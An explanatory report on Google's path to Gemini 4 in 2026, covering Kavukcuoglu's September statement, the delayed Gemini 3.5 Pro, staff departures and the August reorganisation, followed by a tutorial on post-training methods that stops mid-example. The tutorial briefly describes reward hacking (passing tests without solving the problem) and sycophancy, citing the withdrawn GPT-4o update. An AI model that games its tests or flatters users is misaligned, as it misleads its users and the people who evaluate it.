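# Koray Kavukcuoglu's September 2026 statement that Gemini 4 was nearly ready

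## What Kavukcuoglu said about Gemini 4

On 23 September 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said Google was close to releasing Gemini 4, its next flagship AI model. Gemini 4 was then in post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves. Kavukcuoglu said Google wanted to release an early version as soon as possible, well before the end of the year, and update it quickly. Google had last updated its most capable line of models in February, and its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic had since moved ahead. Google announced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, at the end of September and began rolling it out on 13 October, as Li reported in *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

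Kavukcuoglu was speaking in San Francisco at AI Agenda Live, a conference held by The Information, a subscription technology news site. Jessica Lessin, the site's founder and editor-in-chief, interviewed him. The Information reported the news in *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* and published the video of the interview as *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*.

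The words "first interview" need some qualification. Three weeks earlier, *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* (Montti, 2026) covered an interview with the head of Google DeepMind about Gemini's change from a chatbot into an agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Google's *Be in the know of what's next* lists, without a date, an episode of the company's podcast with Kavukcuoglu under his new title. The Information may have meant his first interview with an outside news organisation.

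### Kavukcuoglu's career

Kavukcuoglu had been in charge of DeepMind for exactly seven weeks. On 5 August, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would take over from Hassabis as its leader.

Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind more than 13 years ago, in its early days. He started its deep learning team, which worked on neural networks with many layers, the technique behind all of today's large AI models. Pichai credited him with leading the way on two of the laboratory's best-known early results, DQN and WaveNet. DQN (Deep Q-Network) learned to play Atari video games from the screen's pixels and the score. WaveNet generated speech directly as a sound wave.

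He was later vice president of research and then chief technology officer, according to his official Google biography, *Koray Kavukcuoglu*. He also became Google's chief AI architect, responsible for getting DeepMind's models into Google's products. *The Crisis Appointment* (2025), an essay on a personal website, dates that post to June 2025 and describes it as a new position reporting directly to Pichai.

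Kavukcuoglu has been senior vice president of Google DeepMind since August. Pichai did not name a new chief executive for the laboratory, as Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) noted. Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of the Gemini models, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers. When he spoke about Gemini 4 in September, he was therefore better placed than almost anyone to know its condition, but he also had a strong reason to present it well.

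### The models and the stages of training

Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose AI models, which work with text, images, sound and computer code. They run Google's chatbot, also called Gemini, and features in Search and other products. The whole number in a model's name marks its generation, and a decimal marks an update within that generation. Gemini 3 came out in late 2025 and Gemini 3.1 in February 2026.

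A flagship is a company's most capable model in a given generation. Before Gemini 4, Google used the name Pro for its larger, more capable models and Flash for its smaller, cheaper ones. When Google released Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December 2025, it made the model the default in the Gemini app and stressed its speed, but users could still pick Gemini 3 Pro from the menu (*Release-opmerkingen*, the Dutch edition of Google's update log). Google's *Release notes* recommend Gemini 3.6 Flash for everyday tasks.

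By September 2026, the division between Flash and Pro had become less clear. According to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), Google had kept updating Flash but not Pro, so its highest scorer on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely watched combination of benchmarks, was Gemini 3.8 Flash. The next flagship Kavukcuoglu spoke of would therefore have to beat Google's newest small models as well as its ageing large one.

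Companies build such a model in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of data. For example, it receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. After an enormous number of these steps, the model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it is still a poor assistant because continuing a text is different from doing what a user asks. Post-training then turns this base model into a useful and reliable assistant or agent.

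Throughout training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment. Each checkpoint is a complete model, so a company can test or release one and continue training from the same point. This is how an "early version" of a model can reach the public while work on it continues.

Gemini 4 was in pre-training two months before the interview. Google mentioned Gemini 4 by name in July, when it announced Gemini 3.6 Flash, and described the work as its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", as quoted in 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). In his August message, Hassabis included Gemini 4 among several new models on which he saw great progress. In September, Kavukcuoglu added that the model had moved to the next stage and gave some idea of when people outside Google would get it.

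### Five claims

Taken apart, the statement contains five claims that later events could bear out or contradict:

1. Gemini 4 was in refinement, that is, in post-training.
2. The early results were strong.
3. Google would release an early version as soon as possible.
4. Gemini 4 would arrive before the end of 2026.
5. Rapid updates would follow.

The fullest account of what he said is a Chinese article, *谷歌确认新一代旗舰模型Gemini 4即将推出，有望不用等到年底* (2026), which the technology site IT Home published the next day on the news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix). In it, Kavukcuoglu explains that Google intended to release the early products of post-training as soon as it could because the team had seen the results and found them exciting, so the second and third claims are connected.

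The second claim is the weakest of the five. Kavukcuoglu said how he felt about the results but did not give any. He did not name a benchmark or a rival model, or even say which Gemini model the new one had beaten. "Strong" fairly summarizes his tone, but the claim cannot be tested until there are scores for the released model.

"As soon as possible" is similarly vague. Almost any release date could satisfy it, since only Google knew what was possible. But with it Kavukcuoglu did commit Google to releasing an early checkpoint and improving it in public, rather than waiting for post-training to finish. *Google revela nuevas pistas sobre cuándo llega Gemini 4* (Erard, 2026) likewise describes the plan as an early post-trained version followed by quick iterations.

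Only the fourth claim included a date. From the day of the interview, Google had 99 days until the end of the year.

The fifth can at least be measured against Google's own recent practice. Fortune counted four Flash models in 106 days, or about one a month. To count as "rapid", updates to Gemini 4 would have to come at roughly that pace, even though the model was presumably larger and more expensive to train.

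### What the reports agree on, and where they differ

Most people learned of the interview second-hand, from articles published in several languages within three days of it. These included Schoon's *Google says Gemini 4 release is coming 'as soon as possible'* (2026) in English, Golberg's *Gemini 4 arrive bien plus tôt que prévu* (2026) in French, and Kurfürst's *Gemini 4 se blíží. Google ho chce vydat co nejdříve* (2026) in Czech. In Spanish, besides Erard's article, there was Qué!'s *Gemini 4 de Google DeepMind ya está casi listo* (2026). The reporters all drew on the same interview, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The differences between their articles show which words are probably Kavukcuoglu's and which were added later.

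| Report | Language | Stage of Gemini 4 | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoon | English | "post-training", in quotation marks | "as soon as possible", in quotation marks |
| 凤凰网 | Chinese | early post-training, paraphrase | "well before the end of the year", translated quotation |
| Erard | Spanish | post-training, paraphrase | "well before" the end of the year, translated quotation |
| Golberg | French | post-training, paraphrase | well before the end of 2026, paraphrase |
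| Qué! | Spanish | refinement phase, paraphrase | well before the end of 2026, paraphrase |
| Kurfürst | Czech | final phase of development, paraphrase | much earlier than the end of the year, paraphrase |

"Refinement phase" seems to be an explanation of "post-training" for readers who do not know the term. Schoon put "post-training" in quotation marks and explained it as the phase when developers refine the model's behaviour before a public release. 凤凰网 added a similar note. No report gives "refinement" as a quotation, and both terms describe the same stage.

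The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 said Gemini 4 was in the early part of post-training, while Kurfürst's Czech article said it was in the final phase of development. Both can be true, since post-training is the last big stage of training, but the Czech article suggests a product with little work left and the Chinese one suggests a model with much of its post-training still ahead. The headline in Qué! went furthest and called Gemini 4 almost ready. If the Chinese account is right, the model was nearly ready in the sense that Google was prepared to release it before post-training was finished.

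凤凰网 and Erard both quote the phrase "well before" the end of the year, in two unrelated languages, so Kavukcuoglu probably used that expression or something very close to it. The headline on 凤凰网 had the weaker "before the end of the year", with only the suggestion that readers might not have to wait until then. Erard wrote at one point that Kavukcuoglu had promised the model before December, a firmer deadline than the quoted words support.

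Reports differ on how firmly Kavukcuoglu committed to the timing. According to 凤凰网, he hoped for a release well before the end of the year. Golberg summarized him as saying the model could come out by then, and Erard wrote that he promised it. The direct quotations do not settle the question, but the one on 凤凰网 describes what Google intended, so it is safer to read his statement as an intention than as a promise.

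### The rest of the interview

Google engineers were already using Gemini 4 to run Antigravity, the company's programming tool in which AI agents write and test code, according to Schoon, Erard and 凤凰网. This is the most concrete evidence in the interview for the claim about early results, because programming with agents requires a model to plan, call other tools, read error messages and correct its own mistakes over many steps. A model fresh from pre-training would be of little use for this. But companies routinely try out unfinished models on their own staff, and Kavukcuoglu did not say how well this one did.

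Safety tests and work on safeguards, the restrictions meant to keep a model from giving dangerous help, were under way at the same time. Schoon treated both as part of post-training. Neither was complete on 23 September, so "as soon as possible" also depended on their outcome, regardless of what the engineers thought of the model's abilities.

Part of the conversation was about the gap that Gemini 4 was supposed to close. Kavukcuoglu said that Google had taken a step back after Gemini 3.1 and concentrated on Flash in order to learn faster, and he left open whether it had cancelled the overdue Gemini 3.5 Pro. Asked whether he worried that Google had fallen behind, he replied that he had complete confidence in his team and that Google would certainly always be at the frontier. There were grounds for the question, since Fortune had reported three weeks earlier that Gemini 3.8 Flash was in tenth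 place on the Artificial Analysis index. Qué! attributed Google's hurry to OpenAI in its summary, while Kavukcuoglu attributed it to exciting results.

He also declined to say whether the industry had reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term without an agreed definition that usually means AI able to match people at most kinds of intellectual work. According to 凤凰网, he thought the discussion should instead be about whether developers could build agents that deserve trust. By contrast, Hassabis had told staff in August that he felt AGI was "close at hand".

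Kavukcuoglu returned to the subject two months later on a company podcast. According to Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, he predicted that there would never be a benchmark for AGI, and that the sign of it would be whether people leave decisions to AI products. This differs slightly from his September remark. In September he suggested asking about trust instead of AGI, as the better question, but by November he was treating trust as the sign of AGI. The two versions also measure different things, since people can leave decisions to a system that does not deserve their trust. However, Schock was summarising an article from the news site The Decoder, which was itself a summary, and this may explain some of the difference.

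### What he left out

Kavukcuoglu gave no release date, price or benchmark scores. He did not say how many Gemini 4 models there would be, how large they were, or who would be able to use them first. Golberg pointed out the next day that Google had not disclosed the model's performance or the terms of access.

Two of these omissions bear on the five claims. Erard pointed out that Google might release Gemini 4 only as a Flash model, with no successor to Pro. That would have kept the promise of a Gemini 4 before the end of the year but left Google without the expected new flagship. Erard added that it was unclear whether Gemini 4 was meant to compete with the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

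Kavukcuoglu also did not say who would have access to Gemini 4 when it was released. A company can call a model released when a few hundred outside testers have it, when paying subscribers have it, or when anyone with a free account can use it, and the first and last of these may be weeks or months apart.

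## Why Google went so long without a new flagship model

Google went about seven months without updating its most capable model, mainly because Gemini 3.5 Pro, the successor planned for the summer, was not good enough at programming, according to people inside the company who spoke to several news organisations, nearly always anonymously. In September Kavukcuoglu gave a gentler explanation, saying Google had stepped back to learn faster on Flash. Other reports blamed poor morale, slow internal procedures and the loss of senior researchers. Some evidence supports each of these explanations, but the morale problems and most of the departures probably came too late to have started the delay.

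### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.8 Flash

Cai (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that Google briefly overtook its competitors with Gemini 3 in November 2025 but soon fell behind new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. After releasing Gemini 3.1 in February 2026, Google added only Flash models to the main Gemini line until the end of September.

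| Date | Google | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | |
| 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 | |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic previews Claude Mythos |
| About 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | |
| By mid-July 2026 | | New OpenAI and Meta models, both ahead of Gemini in coding |
| 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash Cyber | |
| About 12 August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | New flagships from OpenAI and Anthropic already out |
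| 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Meta releases Muse Spark 1.3 the same week |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group | OpenAI's frontier model is GPT-6 Astra |

The release dates for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash are approximate. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out on about 19 May, counting Fortune's 106 days back from Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Gemini 3.7 Flash came out three weeks before its successor.

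By Google's numbering, Gemini 3.1 was an update rather than a new generation. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite* puts both models in the "Gemini 3 series", although it also calls them "previous-generation" releases now that Gemini 3.8 Flash is out. Google uses the word "generation" loosely, so the series is the better guide. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, also measured the gap from Gemini 3 and put it at nearly a year. The gap since the large model's last update was about seven months.

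The Flash models were quite capable. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and it can call outside tools and operate a computer. Google charged developers $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. The output price for Gemini 3.5 Flash had been $9, according to 字母榜's *Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌先交了两张草稿纸* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title compares the July releases to scrap paper handed in before the real exam.

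Google published scores that showed a clear improvement on the May model. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% on DeepSWE, a programming test, up from 37%. It scored 83% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, up from 78.4%, and 63.9% on MLE Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, up from 49.7%. In one internal test, it used 55.8% fewer tokens on the same task and its score rose from 85 to 100. Using fewer tokens matters most for agents, which may call a model dozens of times for one job. 字母榜 still judged the new model cheaper than the old one but no smarter. Google had chosen which scores to publish, and they mostly covered coding and agent work.

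Google said Gemini 3.8 Flash matched larger models from rival companies on some benchmarks at a much lower cost. But it ranked only tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, and it could not replace a flagship.

### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Many people had expected Google to launch Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May, according to 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash that month instead, and Pichai said the larger model would come in June. Fortune reports that he promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by name, while Mills reports that he promised the next major model, which most people took to be Gemini 3.5 Pro.

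The model did not launch in June. At the end of the month, Google updated Gemini's training data, hoping to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing. Bloomberg reported this on 16 July and said the model was months behind schedule. Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026) relayed the report the same day. The model was then at most six weeks past Pichai's June date, so if it was months behind, Google must have planned internally for an earlier launch, which fits the expectation of a May release.

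Google's spokesperson replied that the company was releasing a range of models quickly while keeping them good value for customers. The spokesperson also said that partners were already testing 3.5 Pro, an upgraded Flash and other models, and that Google was having productive talks with the US government about model testing. The upgraded Flash came out five days later, announced in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Doshi, 2026). Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing, according to TechNews' *三款 Gemini 輕量模型鞏固生態系* (2026).

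Two people told Cai that by August Google had delayed the model by two months. *谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, took this to mean that Google had set a new date in August. If so, Google missed that date too. Fortune counted three missed deadlines by 10 August.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had produced internal candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro and discarded them because they did not improve enough on Flash. Google could have released one anyway, but customers would have had little reason to pay more for it. Flash also kept improving, so a candidate that had to beat Gemini 3.5 Flash in May would have had to beat Gemini 3.8 Flash by September.

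Google seems never to have formally cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro. Its website still listed the model as "coming soon" on 3 September, and three weeks later Kavukcuoglu left the question open. After Google announced Gemini 4, there was little point in releasing 3.5 Pro. Mills said on the day of the announcement that it "never came out".

### The trouble with coding

Gemini's weakness at coding is the best supported explanation for the delay. Bloomberg, whose report drew on ten current and former employees, said Google spent the extra time trying to improve the model, especially at programming. Cai's sources said internal tests showed Gemini still behind its rivals in areas such as coding. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that the company had failed to make coding a priority. Some of these people may have spoken to more than one reporter, so the reports may not be fully independent. But they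 agree on the main point, and Google's public reply in July did not contradict it.

Coding matters because it has become one of the main commercial uses of AI models and the basis for many kinds of agent. Companies also use coding models to speed up their own research, so a laboratory that is behind in coding risks falling behind in other areas too.

One employee who had worked on training models attributed Google's weakness in agentic coding to its priorities. The company was busy protecting its search business and responding to ChatGPT, and it did not put agentic coding first, according to an Axios report cited in 凤凰网科技's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后* (2026). Co-founder Sergey Brin saw the problem earlier than most. He and others pressed the company to move faster on coding, but rivalry between internal factions held them back, according to former employees cited in 杨's *谷歌大跌5%*, another account of the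 Bloomberg report. Google's cloud division, DeepMind and the Android team were each building their own coding tools for developers, as were some of the consumer product teams.

Google's engineers were also slow to use the technology. Some believed on principle that people should write code. For a time Google restricted its employees from using Gemini to write or analyse code, because it feared that proprietary code would leak into the training data. 杨 wrote that by the time Google relaxed the rule, it had missed many chances to experiment internally. This was a handicap because when thousands of professional programmers use a model every day, they find its mistakes quickly, and the people training it can work on them.

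Google answered that AI now generates 75% of its code, which its engineers then review. That suggests the old reluctance had largely gone by 2026, but it doesn't show how Gemini compares with other models. Google was also trying to fix its organisational problems. Kavukcuoglu was working with the main engineering group to combine the internal coding tools, and earlier in the year DeepMind had set up a team for AI coding under the research engineer Sebastian Borgeaud.

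Four of Cai's sources attributed Google's position to longstanding structural problems. According to 财联社's summary, Google was short of computing power and Gemini's leaders disagreed with each other, so critical areas such as coding did not get enough resources. Google's internal processes were also more cumbersome than its rivals'.

*Google retrasa el lanzamiento de Gemini 3.5 Pro* (Perfil, 2026) reports that Google involves many departments in each launch because it wants to put its models into Search, Maps, YouTube and other products, and that this tends to cause delays. Former employees compared the coordination to boiling an ocean. But Google had the same departments and products when it released Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash three weeks apart. Slow procedures can delay a finished model, but they do not explain why Google threw away candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

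### Did Google choose to concentrate on Flash?

The step back that Kavukcuoglu described makes technical sense. People told the Wall Street Journal that changing a Flash model takes less computing capacity, so several research teams can try different approaches at the same time. An experiment on a Pro model uses more of the capacity that every other team also wants.

The release dates give him some support, since Google's updates came faster over the summer. Google took about nine weeks to get from Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, but only about three weeks for each of the next two updates. Google said AI agents had helped speed up the development of Gemini 3.8 Flash by repeatedly testing and refining the models.

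Google also had a commercial reason. Pichai called Flash the company's "workhorse" series. Google said in its second-quarter results that its models were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute for developers and businesses, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, and that computing supply remained constrained. Fortune pointed out that rising demand and the shortage of chips gave Google a strong incentive to improve the models that were cheapest to run.

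Kavukcuoglu placed the step back after Gemini 3.1, which came out in February, but Google was clearly trying to release Gemini 3.5 Pro for most of the period that followed. Pichai promised a new large model in May, Google changed the training data in June, and partners were testing the model in July. Google would hardly have done this if it had decided after Gemini 3.1 to leave its large model alone for a while.

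More likely, Google worked on Flash and Pro side by side and gradually shifted its effort to Flash because Flash was improving quickly and Pro was not. If so, Kavukcuoglu described a real decision but left out the failure that led to it. Google may also have preferred to save its larger experiments for Gemini 4, whose pre-training was already under way in July. That would make sense when chips were scarce, though nobody at Google seems to have said so publicly.

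### Morale and the Pentagon contract

Axios published a different explanation on 23 July. Half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees had told it that poor morale was contributing to the delays (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026).

Part of the unhappiness was about a contract that Google agreed to in the last week of April. According to Axios's *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), it lets the US Department of Defense use Google's models for "all lawful use", including in classified settings, on terms reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. Several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the contract, and Axios's sources said it often came up in exit interviews. One person said those who objected on moral grounds faced a continuous battle, which had left them emotionally exhausted. In *Why I left Google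 DeepMind* (2026), one of those who resigned writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign the contract, despite the writer's warning that it might. The writer left when Google signed.

Other employees were tired of always being a step behind the competition. One of them told Axios, "We're behind," according to 凤凰网科技's translation.

Google denied that morale was holding back its models or that large numbers of people had left because of the contract. It said that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, and that more than 90% of the people it offered AI jobs had accepted. The Next Web's *Google's Gemini delay exposes a deeper problem* (2026) also noted that Google disputed the account.

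Google's figures are fairly good evidence against a mass exodus, but they are less useful for judging who left, because the departure of one leading researcher barely changes a percentage. The dates are a better test of the morale explanation. Google signed the contract only about three weeks before its May conference, where many people had expected to see Gemini 3.5 Pro. A flagship model takes many months to build, so the contract can hardly be why the model wasn't ready by then, though it could have slowed the later attempts. The low morale of employees who were tired of being behind was at least partly a result of the delays, and may then have added to them.

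### The researchers who left

The departures raise the same problem of cause and effect. Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis for their work on predicting protein shapes, went to Anthropic. By 23 June, Kahn (2026) was reporting doubts in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* about whether the laboratory could stay at the forefront.

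Shazeer's departure is the one that could most easily have hurt Gemini 3.5 Pro, because he helped lead the project and left around the time it was due. Jumper's best-known work was in biology. Bloomberg's sources described the other departures mainly as a result of the delay, saying that some researchers left out of frustration, with Anthropic among the main destinations.

There is little direct evidence that any single departure delayed the model. None of the people who described its coding problems to Bloomberg or Reuters seems to have blamed them on the loss of a particular researcher. Still, Google lost people who knew how to build these models to the two companies it was trying to catch, which must have hurt it somewhat.

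### The reorganisation of 5 August

Google's leaders had been worried since at least the spring. In April, when Anthropic had just previewed its powerful Claude Mythos model, Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that DeepMind had to move faster. He no longer had an executive title, but according to Cai he used his influence as a co-founder to steer resources towards certain areas, especially recursive self-improvement.

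In the reorganisation that put Kavukcuoglu in charge, Hassabis gave up the daily running of DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reported that Hassabis wrote on social media that the change would let him concentrate on long-term strategy and scientific breakthroughs, including his work at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

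Pichai gave speed as the reason, writing "We have to accelerate all this work" in a message quoted by Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google was also concentrating its AI leadership at its headquarters in Mountain View, California, and Kavukcuoglu had already moved there, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Google had been reducing the independence of London-based DeepMind for years. At a staff meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that several nontechnical teams would move out of DeepMind and into Google itself.

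The change was smaller than it looked, at least for Gemini. Five people told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had taken over model development more than a year earlier, and two said that Hassabis had handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023. So Kavukcuoglu was already in charge of Gemini when it took the lead in November 2025, and he was still in charge when Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its deadlines. When he explained the delay, he was therefore explaining a problem with a project he ran.

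The reorganisation also cannot explain why Gemini 4 was close to release seven weeks later. Pre-training was already under way in July, and Hassabis had praised the model's progress in his August note to staff. In August, Kavukcuoglu gained more authority over decisions such as when to release the model. According to 财联社, he also got the final say on major matters at DeepMind.

Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat, four prominent researchers, left on the same day to found a company called Discovery Loop. Dean had been at Google for 27 years and was its chief scientist. Discovery Loop aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, which means its legal purpose includes a public good as well as profit. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google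 DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

Pichai's message to staff named only Dean and Ghemawat. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, found the other two on the new company's website and pointed out that Dean and Vinyals were Gemini's two technical co-leads. Shazeer was already at OpenAI, so Gemini had lost three of its leaders within a few months.

There are several accounts of why Dean left, and they are compatible. Pichai wrote that Dean wanted to try something new. Dean told the New York Times that a team outside a public company can make decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. A note added on 5 August to *Why I left Google DeepMind* presents Dean's departure as honouring a pledge, which connects it with the military contract. Dean and Vinyals were still at Google when Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its date in June, so their departure cannot have caused the original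 delay.

Alphabet's shares fell on the news that day, by about 5% according to Nolan, or 4% according to Cai. They had already dropped by nearly 5% during trading on 16 July, after Bloomberg's report on Gemini 3.5 Pro.

### How far behind was Google?

By the summer there was strong evidence that Google's best models had fallen behind. Google's own tests showed Gemini behind in coding. In the weeks before Bloomberg's report, OpenAI and Meta released models that widened the gap, and by the middle of August OpenAI and Anthropic had released new flagships while Google had released only Flash. No Gemini model was in the top ten on a ranking by OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. In early September Meta overtook Google on the Artificial Analysis index, and Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, made fun of Google on social media.

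The index and the OpenRouter ranking compared Flash models with much larger and more expensive ones, because Flash was what Google had. They show that Google lacked a competitive flagship, but they don't show whether its researchers could have built one. The discarded candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro are stronger evidence that they couldn't, since Google had tried to build a flagship and was not satisfied with the result.

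Pichai answered in his August message that Google had the talent, computing power and distribution to compete. Both of Gemini's technical co-leads resigned the same day, which made the claim about talent awkward, although Google could point to its recruitment figures.

He had a stronger case on computing power. Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and had pledged to spend as much as S$262.5 billion (about US$205 billion) in 2026 to support its AI plans, but it still did not have enough chips. DeepMind and the cloud division, which rents computing power to outside customers, had been arguing over how to share them, and senior cloud staff hoped that Kavukcuoglu's appointment would ease the tension. The spending also strained Google's finances. In July the company reported that its free cash flow, the money left after investment, had turned negative.

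Distribution was the best of the three arguments. Google can put a new model into Search, Maps and YouTube, so it can reach a huge number of people without having the best model. This let it withstand being behind for a while, which a smaller company could not do. Demand for its models was growing quickly despite the missing flagship, and cloud revenue had risen by 82%, according to an analyst cited by 凤凰网科技.

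But all three are reasons to expect that Google could catch up, and Pichai did not claim that it already had. In the preceding months, he and other executives had conceded that it was still behind in some areas. They said Google was at the frontier in certain areas, such as generating video, and committed to catching up in others.

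## What happens to a model during refinement

Developers usually begin post-training by showing the model examples of good answers, then let it make its own attempts and adjust it towards the better ones. At the end they choose one of the saved checkpoints to release. Google has said that it trains Gemini with these general methods, but it has published very little about how it applied them to Gemini 4.

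The table lists the usual steps. In practice, developers overlap and repeat them, and return to an earlier one when a test reveals a weakness.

| Step | Input | Operation | Output | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Requests paired with good answers | Make the example answers more probable | A model that follows instructions | It copies errors and habits too |
| Preferences | Pairs of answers and a verdict on each pair | Train a second model to predict the verdicts | A reward model that can score any answer | It overrates answers that merely look good |
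| Checkable tasks | Problems with an automatic test | Reward the attempts that pass | Better reasoning and code | The model passes the test without solving the problem |
| Long tasks with tools | Jobs in a software environment | Reward the result of many actions | An agent | Small errors add up, and nobody knows which action to credit |
| Choosing a checkpoint | Saved copies and their test scores | Compare them | One model to release | The winner was lucky, or is weak at something nobody tested |

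### Training on example answers

Training on examples, called supervised fine-tuning, works much like pre-training, except that the model learns to predict good answers to requests. People or other models write these answers, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each one.

The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is minus the logarithm of that probability. (All logarithms here are natural.) Suppose the answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the loss is −log 0.36, or about 1.02. If training raises the first probability to 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.50 and the loss falls to about 0.69.

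A few thousand good examples can be enough to teach a base model to answer a question instead of adding more questions. Companies use examples to teach other habits too. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company post-trained the model on various tasks and tool use, and showed it demonstrations of when to refuse a request.

The weakness of the method is that the model imitates whatever is in the examples. It can even learn to give confident answers without the facts to support them. If an expert's answer contains an obscure date that the model never picked up in pre-training, training still pushes it to produce a date, and it may learn to supply dates whether or not it has learned the correct ones. The examples also contain only finished answers, so the model gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

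### Learning a reward from preferences

Many requests have no single right answer, and people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one. So developers have the model write two answers to the same request and ask a person to choose. They can also ask another AI model, usually guided by written principles, which is faster and cheaper than asking a person. They then train a separate reward model to predict the choices. It takes a request and an answer and scores the answer.

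Suppose the reward model gives the better answer 2.0 and the worse one 0.5. The difference is 1.5. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns that difference into the probability that a judge would prefer the better answer, which is about 0.82. The loss for the pair is:

loss = −log sigmoid(reward of the better answer − reward of the worse answer) = −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20

If the reward model had the two scores the wrong way round, the difference would be −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Two equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The strength of the correction depends on how wrong the prediction was, so the training program corrects the reversed pair about four and a half times as strongly as the correctly ordered one. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, and a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself.

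The formula comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI used the same approach to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

A reward model learns only from its judges' preferences, and judges tend to prefer long, confident and agreeable answers. A model trained heavily on such a reward can learn to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users. OpenAI later said that the update's changes, which included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check.

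### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

A reward model scores answers, but the assistant changes only when developers use those scores in reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, they often don't need a reward model, because an ordinary program can compare a solution with the known answer or run code against tests.

The model makes several attempts at each task. Suppose it makes eight and two pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In one common method, the training program subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each attempt's reward, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. It then makes the passing attempts more probable and the failing ones less probable. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers therefore need tasks that the current model passes only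 some of the time, and they have to keep replacing them as it improves.

A model that does nothing but chase reward can lose much of what it could do before, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The aim is to maximise:

expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

β sets how large the penalty for change is. The divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers, and it is zero if nothing has changed.

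Take a request with two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. A earns a reward of 0, B earns 1, and β is 0.5. The best policy, meaning the best rule for how often to give each answer, multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward / β) and rescales the results to add up to one:

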